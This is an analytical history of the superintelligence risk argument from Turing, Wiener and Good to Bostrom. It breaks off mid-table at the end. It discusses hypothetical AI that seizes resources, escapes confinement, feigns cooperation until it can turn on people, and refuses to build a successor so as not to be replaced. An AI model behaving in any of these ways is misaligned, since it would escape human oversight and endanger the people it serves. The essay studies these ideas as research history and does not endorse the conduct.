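# The superintelligence risk argument before 2014: how it was put together, from Turing to Bostrom

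## The argument and its premises

The superintelligence risk argument is that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), but other authors had published its premises over the preceding six decades, often for quite different purposes. Comparing what those authors wrote requires a fixed list of premises and a few definitions.

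### Existential risk, and two kinds of goal

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term existential risk, which is more exact than "destroy humanity". Its definition, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers both the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future can therefore count as an existential catastrophe. The Alignment Forum entry gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Extinction alone would make a poor definition because, as the philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

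The argument also depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means to a final goal. Most people file a tax return, but Bostrom (2012) remarked in *The Superintelligent Will* that one would not normally say they have a "drive" to do it. They file because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most other things they want. Similarly, a machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi might have the instrumental goal of getting a second computer.

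The 2014 book apparently never defines final goals. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post about it, explains them as an agent's reason for being, the aims that guide everything else it does. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), final goals can be anything at all, while very different agents often share instrumental goals.

In this argument, words like "goal" and "want" do not imply feelings. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article published some months before the book, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) say that a machine with no consciousness could still be far better than people at steering the future towards its goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper uses "intelligence" in a similarly limited sense, to mean skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve ends.

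### The argument as it stood in 2014

By 2014 the argument ran roughly as follows. People can build machines more intelligent than themselves. Once a machine can design machines as well as its makers can, it can improve its own design, and the improved machine can do the same with more skill, so going from human level to far beyond it may take little time. The resulting machine could overcome any human opposition. Intelligence alone would not give it good goals, and nearly any goal would give it reason to protect itself and gather resources, including those people need to live. Its makers could in principle give it a goal that is good for people, but stating such a goal precisely enough is very hard, and neither confinement nor fixed rules would control a machine that had the wrong one. People will not simply leave the machine unbuilt, because each firm and each state has reason to fear that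 a rival will build it first. So, unless somebody takes effective precautions, the arrival of superintelligence may well end in an existential catastrophe.

The "may well" is deliberate. Betz's (2017) map of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the conclusion with two hedges: a machine intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of such an explosion.

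### The eight premises

- *Feasibility*: people can build machines more intelligent than themselves. Computers already outdo everyone at arithmetic and chess, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom see reason to expect similarly large gains in general reasoning.
- *Explosion*: such machines, once they exist, would improve themselves or their successors very fast. In his 2014 book Bostrom pictures a train that reaches "Humanville Station", the level of human intelligence, and goes straight through.
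- *Power*: a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Other animals have stronger muscles than people, yet the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) puts humanity in the gorillas' place.
- *Goal independence*: high intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Bostrom, who in 2012 named a version of this the orthogonality thesis, imagined an AI that cares about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.
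- *Convergent subgoals*: most final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, keep its goals and gain resources. A machine that only wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could still use the matter and energy people depend on to run more computers.
- *Value specification*: stating what people value precisely enough for a machine to pursue it safely is very hard. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* recounts an example of Bostrom's, in which machines with the task of making humans smile implant electrodes in everyone's facial muscles.
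- *Containment*: neither confinement nor fixed rules would hold a superintelligence safely. In another of Bostrom's examples in The Week, machines with a rule never to harm humans obey it by preventing any humans from being born.
- *Competition*: rivalry between firms and states will keep people from stopping the work. A government that expects a great advantage from being first has reason to hurry, and reason to skimp on safety while it does.

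### What each premise supports

The danger comes from combining the power, goal-independence and convergent-subgoals premises. In Betz's map, they lead directly to the claim that a superintelligence would probably take control of the Earth's resources. Without the power premise, a machine with the wrong goals could do only limited damage, such as wasting a budget or wrecking a database, before somebody shut it down. If goals were not independent of intelligence, a very powerful machine might be benevolent just because it was so intelligent.

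Convergent subgoals matter because goal independence alone does not show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. A superintelligence that cared only about counting sand could do so and leave everyone in peace. It would be dangerous only if counting sand gave it reason to take things that people need, or to remove people who might interfere.

The argument needs the feasibility premise, since without it there is no machine to worry about. It is less clear that the argument needs the explosion premise. That premise is central to the version in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's book as a chain of propositions: machine intelligence is easy to improve, so it undergoes an explosion; the explosion gives one system a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to prevail over everyone else; and the system with that lead determines the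 fate of humanity. In this version, the power premise rests on the speed of improvement. If machines improved slowly, many of them might reach a high level at about the same time, under different owners, and people would have years to notice mistakes and correct them.

An abrupt change could also happen without self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe what they call a computing overhang, in which computing power keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach. If somebody then wrote that software, there would be enough hardware to run enormous numbers of copies, which might soon outnumber people and think thousands or millions of times faster. Someone who doubts the explosion premise can therefore still expect a sudden shift in power. The gorilla comparison depends only on the size of the gap in intelligence, not on the speed of the change.

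The value-specification, containment and competition premises rule out ways of avoiding the danger. Goal independence, the premise that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, implies that a superintelligence could have a kind goal. But Bostrom noted in 2012 that his thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and that it does not make it easy in practice to give a machine a goal that respects people. He thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that values nothing but the decimals of pi. If he is wrong and good goals are easy to write down, most of the danger goes away for any builder who means well.

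Even a builder who could copy human values exactly would copy any mistakes in them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had made their own values the machines' final goal. The Greeks kept slaves, and the machines would have had no reason to end slavery. Present-day values presumably contain mistakes too.

Confinement, if it worked, would make a wrong goal fairly harmless. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that it pits human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that nobody should be confident the humans would win. Good behaviour in confinement would also prove little. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a machine whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and turn against them once it expects to get more by destroying them. This second point depends on the convergent-subgoals premise,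 so a reader who rejects that premise has less reason to doubt confinement.

The argument needs the competition premise to answer anyone who proposes avoiding the danger by not building the machine. Competition also limits what successful confinement would achieve, because a team that has confined its own machine probably has other teams close behind it, and some of them may be less careful. Betz's map reaches its conclusion without a competition premise. In it, the claim that superintelligence may come rests on the number of technical routes to it and on the help that intelligent systems give in building better ones.

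The argument could be invalid even if all eight premises are true. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses an objection of this kind by Müller and Cannon. They reduce the argument to two premises and find that one concerns general intelligence while the other, the orthogonality thesis, concerns only instrumental intelligence. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and its conclusion does not follow. Häggström answers that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. That seems right as far as the danger goes, since a machine that plans better than its opponents can beat them without being wise.

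A premise can also be true in a weaker form than the argument needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the premise about convergent subgoals establishes the strong version on which the conclusion rests. A machine may have some reason to gain resources without that reason being strong enough to make it take everything from everyone.

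An example in Bostrom's 2012 paper partly closes this gap. A machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then use further resources to check the count again and again, because every check makes success slightly more certain. Bostrom adds that the machine would do this only if using the extra resources had no significant downside for it and no other action would serve its goal better. Human resistance would be a downside, so the example works best for a machine that has already overcome it.

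### Five marks for comparing versions

A premise is *argued for* if the author gives reasons for it, and *asserted* if the author states it without giving reasons. It is *silently assumed* if the author never states it but the author's conclusion fails without it. It is *denied* if the author rejects it, and *absent* if it does not appear and the conclusion does not need it. The marks record how an author handled a premise, not whether the premise is true or the argument for it is good.

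Here is an invented argument, two sentences long:

Nothing in nature limits intelligence to the level of the human brain, so engineers could build a machine that outthinks every living general. It would seize the world's armies, and no locked room would hold it, but governments can easily agree never to build one.

| Premise | Mark | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for | The author gives a reason: the brain is not the upper limit |
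| Explosion | Absent | Engineers build the machine directly, and nothing depends on its improving itself |
| Power | Asserted | The machine "would seize the world's armies", with no account of how |
| Goal independence | Silently assumed | A machine that grew peaceable as it grew intelligent would leave the armies alone |
| Convergent subgoals | Silently assumed | Otherwise the machine has no evident reason to want armies |
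| Value specification | Silently assumed | If good goals were easy to write down, engineers could build a safe machine and nobody would need a ban |
| Containment | Asserted | "No locked room would hold it", with no reason |
| Competition | Denied | Governments "can easily agree" |

The entries for silent assumptions are the least certain, because they depend on a guess about what the author had in mind. This author may have been thinking of a machine built for conquest. Such a machine would seize armies because conquest was its final goal, and the convergent-subgoals premise would be absent. Where a text allows two readings like this, the mark is a judgement, and another reader might fairly choose differently.

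Leaving out a premise is often not a fault, because many texts don't need all of them. Someone who only wants to show that machines can surpass people needs only the feasibility premise. Bostrom's 2012 paper is about what a superintelligence would want, so it can take the machine's existence as given. Other authors expected the same future but did not consider it a disaster. In Muehlhauser and Bostrom's account, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robotic corporations eventually to overrun humanity and take its resources, and he suggested that people think of the robots as their "mind children". A writer who accepts that outcome does not need to prove that the machines would be hard to control.

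## Turing and Wiener on machines that take control, 1951–1964

The mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener each published roughly half of the argument before anyone combined the two. Turing expected thinking machines to take control, but he did not say what goals they would have. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), explained how a machine could ruin its owners by doing exactly what they had told it. His explanation applies even to machines much less intelligent than people.

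### Turing's forecast

Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed each guest's talk. He considered what would follow if people built machines that think. He expected the machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He therefore concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage" (quoted in the article *Irony with a Point*).

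Turing credited the idea of a takeover to Samuel Butler, telling his listeners that it would happen in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872. *Mocking AI Panic* points out that both men used the word "superseded". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also named Butler as a forerunner. He thought the danger had grown since Butler's time because Butler's machines had only power, while those of 1960 had some capacity for thought and communication.

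In a second broadcast, *Can digital computers think?*, on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines are possible. He started from the fact that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program and enough storage it can print the same answers as any other calculating machine. So if the brain is a machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated, a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain.

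Turing listed the weak points in his argument. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. The computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, unless engineers found better ways to store information. The biggest problem was that nobody knew what program to write. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell its answers from a person's.

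These arguments support the possibility of machines at the human level. *Can Digital Computers Think?* goes further only in remarking that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do". The two reasons in the lecture add a little support, since a machine that never dies can go on learning and machines that converse can pass on what they have learned. But neither reason shows that the improvement would be quick or involves a machine that designs a better machine. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, later supplied that step.

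By "soon", Turing meant that machines would overtake people soon after they started to think. He did not think this was close, and told his Third Programme audience only that, if it happened at all, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

Turing did not explain how greater intelligence would give machines control. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede people, which resembles the later comparison with gorillas. In the May talk he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and the harm he mentioned in that case was to human pride.

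It is unclear how seriously Turing meant this forecast. He introduced the pigs and rats while discussing what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, meaning people's dislike of the idea. *Irony with a Point* notes that in the lecture he had in mind intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and he may have been teasing them. But he also said the danger "can give us anxiety", and he refused to comfort his listeners with the usual claim that some human trait is beyond any machine. The most natural reading is that he enjoyed provoking his audience with a forecast he thought might well come true.

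### Wiener's two claims

Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* grew out of a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He returned to the subject in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). There he claimed first that a machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may not be the purpose they want.

Wiener had in mind a real program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score. The score combines measures such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its finished games and changes the weights so that positions common in won games score higher. In Wiener's example, weights of 9, 4 and 4 might become 10, 3 and 2. The program's style of play changes as it learns, but success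 still means winning by the rules.

Judging a checkers-playing machine by whether it wins does no harm, since winning by the rules is exactly what the player wants. Wiener pointed out that few other activities have such a clear test. Nobody had written rules for what makes a translation good, for example, so he wanted a human expert to keep judging the machine's translations. When people substitute a formal test for their real purpose, the machine will learn to satisfy the test and ignore everything the test leaves out.

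Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son, and offers them £200. They had not said that they wanted the money only if their son lived. Bostrom's machines that use electrodes to make people smile go wrong in the same way.

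The second claim is that a machine may act too fast for people to correct it. Wiener reasoned that people usually get what they want by taking a step, comparing the result with what they expected, and adjusting. Even if they stated their purpose badly, they can turn back when things start to go wrong. To do this with a machine, they need a way to stop it and information that arrives early enough to show that it needs stopping. Wiener pointed out that being able to stop the machine is not enough without that information. He compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles work but give him no feedback about his position.

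Speed is only part of the problem. Wiener also thought that automatic programming takes away the designer's understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, so even someone watching it closely may not see what it is about to do. In one of his examples, which involves no great speed, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum production, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

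Wiener's argument depends on both claims. If the owner can inspect the machine and stop it in time, a wrong purpose only wastes some work. If the purpose is right, the machine's speed does no harm. Wiener therefore concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

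### A war machine that plays for points

Wiener cared most about the example of a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its builders could not train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use a war game, which needs a rule for who has won.

In an invented example, a machine can choose between two policies. If it attacks, its side destroys ten enemy cities and loses nine of its own. If it holds back, neither side loses any.

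| Scoring rule | Attack | Hold back | What the machine learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each enemy city destroyed | 10 | 0 | Attack |
| The same, minus one point for each own city lost | 1 | 0 | Attack |
| The same, minus two points for each own city lost | −8 | 0 | Hold back |

Under the first rule, the machine wins on points and the country is ruined. The second rule mentions the country's own losses, but the machine still attacks. The third rule gives the right answer in this case, but if an attack cost four cities instead of nine, the machine would score two points for attacking and would attack. None of the rules counts hunger, disease or fallout.

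Builders usually find such faults by using a machine, but the first real test of this one would be a nuclear war, so they would discover its faults only after the missiles had landed. Wiener added that there were no experts on nuclear war, because nobody had fought one in which both sides had such weapons. He also suspected that generals and missile companies had an interest in low estimates of the damage.

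Wiener thought that building machines to fail harmlessly might be necessary but was certainly not sufficient. A pump that breaks down by emptying itself, for example, is better than one that bursts. But an engineer can prepare in this way only for a danger that somebody has already recognised, and Wiener thought that a remote danger of human extinction might go unrecognised until we were already facing it.

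None of this requires a superintelligence. Wiener wrote that machines often outdo people at particular tasks without being more intelligent, and he expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. In one passage about machines dominating people, he argued that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the two do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have ruled his duller Roman master. He wrote that as machines become more capable, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes closer. The analogy is weak because the Greek slave already had wishes of his own before his master bought him.

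### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose checkers program had given Wiener his best evidence, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. The newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes the sentence containing this last claim with the added words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that it derives from these by rules the programmer also specified. He says that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

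Samuel's objection mostly misses Wiener's first claim. Wiener agreed that the machine pursues what its makers put into it, and that was his complaint. Samuel words his objection as if what programmers intend and what they specify were the same thing. In the war game they differ, because the programmers intend their country to survive but specify points as the goal. The loss of nine cities follows from the scoring rule and requires neither magic nor a will of the machine's own.

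Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase "subsidiary intentions". These are instrumental goals, and a programmer who writes the rules for deriving them need not know which ones the machine will derive. Turing had made a similar point in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in answer to Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people know how to order it to do. He replied that a machine does carry out its orders, but the people who give them need not know the consequences, just as a gardener who plants a seed need not understand germination. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen everything his program would do, he should have beaten it easily, yet for a time it beat him rather consistently.

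Samuel eventually learned to beat his program, however, and he had the stronger argument on one point. Wiener had written in 1960 that such programs "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers, but a programmer who loses to a machine at checkers can still switch it off and reprogram it. Samuel's denial that machines have wills also weakens Turing's forecast and the passage about the Greek slave, because neither Turing nor Wiener explained why a machine would want to rule anybody. Neither gave the answer that Samuel's own reasoning allows, that control might be a subsidiary intention, useful for whatever the programmer had specified.

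The refutation does not affect the claim about speed, because even if every intention in a machine comes from its programmer, he can still find his mistake too late.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. That was true, but it is poor evidence about a machine with authority to start a nuclear war. In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that machines threaten people only as an embodiment of human "stupidities and shortcomings". A war machine with a badly written points score would embody just such a shortcoming, so the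 two men may have disagreed less than Samuel supposed.

### Which premises each of them had

| Premise | Turing, 1951 | Wiener, 1960–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: a computer can imitate any calculating machine, and the brain may be one | Absent: the danger needs only machines that outdo people at particular tasks |
| Explosion | Asserted: his two reasons explain continued improvement, not its speed | Absent |
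| Power | Asserted: control follows from intelligence, with no account of how | Absent from the main argument, where people give the machine its power; asserted in the slave passage |
| Goal independence | Absent: he did not say the machines would rule badly | Asserted: a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals |
| Convergent subgoals | Silently assumed: otherwise the machines have no evident reason to take control | Absent: the harm comes from the task itself |
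| Value specification | Absent | Argued for |
| Containment | Silently assumed in the lecture, left open in the May talk | Argued for, though about ordinary machines: a switch is little use to somebody who does not know when to press it |
| Competition | Absent: he considered what would follow if people built the machines | Absent: he suspected both superpowers of considering such machines, but did not argue that rivalry would keep them from stopping |

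Turing's mark for convergent subgoals could reasonably be different. He may have imagined people gradually handing over control because the machines were better at everything, which would not require the machines to have control as a goal.

Wiener came closer to the explosion premise than the table shows. Much of *God and Golem, Inc.* describes how one machine could copy the working pattern of another, with small errors that later copies would inherit. He saw that this allows a kind of evolution by natural selection among machines. But he was interested in the comparison with living things, and did not ask whether the descendants would be more intelligent than their ancestors.

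## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959–1998

Good gave reasons for the explosion premise, which Turing had only asserted and Wiener had left out. He had been Turing's chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that the two men discussed intelligent machines there. Readers mostly know Good's idea from a paragraph he published in 1965, but he had published earlier versions. He traced the idea to a book review he wrote in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts.

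### The IBM lecture

In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial nerve cells that would learn to tell shapes apart. On the last page, Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough thinking machine, perhaps for $100 million. Its owners could then use it to design a better one. Good thought that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work.

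Good wrote that this could end in "a Utopia" or in "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He did not say how to do that or suggest that it would be hard. Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes came a year later.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt, because he thought no artificial brain would be of much use until it was near a critical size. The time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones would therefore be short. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is an early argument for developing one technology before another for safety.

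Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. The guess assumed that somebody would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He argued that electronic parts might soon work a million times as fast as nerve cells, and that engineers can choose among designs intelligently, while evolution is wasteful and blind.

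Elsewhere in the lecture, Good defined a higher type of learning, in which a system improves how it improves its procedures. He did not connect this with the explosion, in which one machine designs another.

### From a lizard to Newton

Good returned to the subject in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that he edited. In his own chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that most of the difficulty comes well before reaching the human level. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably get to a baby at many times the expense, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to the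 baby Newton and beyond. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

The argument uses the time evolution took over a step to measure how hard that step would be for an engineer. That is doubtful, because evolution was not trying to produce intelligence and may have been slow to reach the lizard for other reasons. The argument does give some support to the idea that the distance from an ordinary person to Newton is small compared with the distance from nothing to an ordinary person.

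Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. He considered that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large, and that this would explain why people as a whole are not much more intelligent than they are. But he found other explanations more acceptable. For instance, a human head may already be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine. If there is a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way past it.

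In this essay, Good described an explosion of science, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever made. An editor objected in a note that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a very long time to solve some problems. The general point is sound, because greater intelligence speeds up research only where a lack of intelligence is holding it back. But the editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, since there may be nothing there to discover.

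Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, the middle of his earlier estimate, counting 20 years from the lecture. He expected the machines to give useful political and economic advice. He thought they would have to, because they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient robots they designed would cause unemployment.

Good also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one because it did not wish to be replaced. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

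Several such machines might come into conflict, so Good wanted there to be eventually only one "oracle", under the control of the United Nations. He was not very worried about there being one American and one Russian machine. They would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. He was at least half joking, but he did not explain how the United Nations would control machines that could make such a decision. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a history of ideas about AI risk, the superpowers' race produces a computer that improves itself until it can take control of the planet.

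### The paragraph of 1965

The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to the later definition of a superintelligence. His argument then takes only two sentences. Written out in steps, it runs:

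1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, which is the "intelligence explosion".
5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

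The third step does not follow from the first two. A machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design something better than itself. If the first machine was the best people could build, a better designer ought to be able to improve on it, but only if improvement is possible. The argument therefore needs the premise that there is no limit to improvement, or at least none near the first machine. Good had discussed this in 1962 but left it out of the 1965 paragraph.

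The fourth step requires each gain in intelligence to make the next gain achievable. A new machine may be a better designer than the last one and still face a harder task, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. If difficulty grows faster than ability, progress becomes very slow. Yudkowsky examined how these growth rates compare in 2008, and Chalmers formalized the whole argument in 2010.

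The six steps also leave out time. A machine that took thirty years to design its successor would satisfy all six, but few people would call the result an explosion. The steps show only what the machines could do, so the argument also needs a machine or its owner to want the better machine. Good partly addressed this by repeating his answer about the selfish machine, which he now credited to a science fiction story. Barrat calls Good's paragraph a "simple and elegant proof". It is elegant, but Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for an argument with this many unstated premises.

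### Double the cost

In August 1962, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good used the intelligence explosion to answer him. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. By this reasoning, Bowden should have compared the machine's price with the value of everything it would go on to invent, rather than with the price of a person.

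The paper gives no calculation for "double". Good probably based it on the argument about the lizard, since he also wrote that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. His own figures weaken this argument. He had told his IBM audience that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex as a person, and in 1965 he cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many. (He added that some whales might be ultraintelligent.) The number of neurons is evidently a poor guide to intelligence, so a builder who spent twice as much might gain very little from more of the same parts, and would have to know what to spend the money on.

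To show that the expense was worthwhile, Good borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. But when he considered how much spending the machine would justify, he counted only the chance of success and left out the possibility that its value would be negative.

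### What quotations leave out

The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat found that writers who quote the famous paragraph almost always omit this sentence and the proviso about docility. An online page of quotations from Good includes the opening sentence but omits the proviso, putting a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make".

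The sentence about survival matters because it implies that delay is dangerous too. If humanity will probably die out without the machine, refusing to build it is no longer the safe choice, and a considerable risk from the machine may be worth taking. Good wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems created by "microbes and men", but he did not say what humanity would die of without it. Barrat names the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which is a reasonable guess about somebody writing soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Good's argument is incomplete, since people might survive those dangers without the machine.

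The proviso turns what seems to be a promise that people can stop inventing and enjoy the results into an admission that they do not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it. This plan is odd because a machine that tells its owners the truth about how to control it is already fairly well under control, and a machine that isn't docile can give them bad advice. The plan makes more sense if the machine is docile at first and its owners ask early enough for its advice to help them control its more intelligent successors. Good did not discuss this, and Vinge later remarked that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

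### Assemblies and meaning

These questions take up about three of the paper's fifty-odd pages. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store memories and meanings, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Good's version, a word or a thought corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for up to half a second. When the assembly breaks up, smaller groups within it stay active for perhaps ten seconds and influence which assembly comes next. The meaning of a statement consists roughly of the groups it leaves active. Storing meanings saves space because the same idea can be worded in many ways. If two ideas can each be worded in a hundred ways, the brain needs only one link between their meanings instead of ten thousand between the sentences that express them.

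Good included all this because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which its teachers would train by reward and punishment, much as they would a child. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one before the end of the century. In the 1962 essay he had noted that such training tends to produce decisions whose logic the designers do not fully understand. Wiener had seen this as a source of danger, but Good did not ask whether a machine trained this way would be docile.

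### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, based on an argument he had already published. His additions were mainly practical. He emphasised the dangers as well as the promise, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help countries cooperate, an idea that resembles his earlier hopes for the oracle.

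A much greater change came in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He submitted one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant and close friend since 1980. She remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and she found Barrat a copy of the biography among his papers.

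In the passage Barrat prints, Good says he wrote the opening sentence of the 1965 paper "during the Cold War" and now suspects that its word "survival" should be "extinction". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

The passage is short and gives no argument beyond mentioning competition, and Barrat, who found it, was writing a book with the same gloomy conclusion. But the words are Good's, and they are clear. Barrat calls them a U-turn, which fits the sentence about survival but fits Good's views as a whole less well. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958, and in 1965 he said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. By 1998 he seems to have moved from thinking a terrible outcome possible to thinking it likely.

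The correction was not added to the paper. Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued the paper as a technical report in 2005, and the abstract in the university's record of the report still begins with the original sentence.

### Good's premises

| Premise | 1959 lecture and 1962 essay | 1965 paper | 1998 note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: electronic parts are fast, and the last step in evolution was short | Argued for: a large neural network could learn as a child does | Silently assumed |
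| Explosion | Argued for | Argued for, but with unstated premises | Absent: machines could take over without one |
| Power | Asserted: the machines might exterminate humanity | Silently assumed: otherwise it would hardly matter whether the machine was docile | Asserted: the machines will take over |
| Goal independence | Asserted: people must give the machines the aim of serving them | Silently assumed: the machine may or may not be docile | Silently assumed: otherwise the machines would grow too kind to cause extinction |
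| Convergent subgoals | Absent | Absent | Silently assumed: otherwise the machines have no evident reason to take over |
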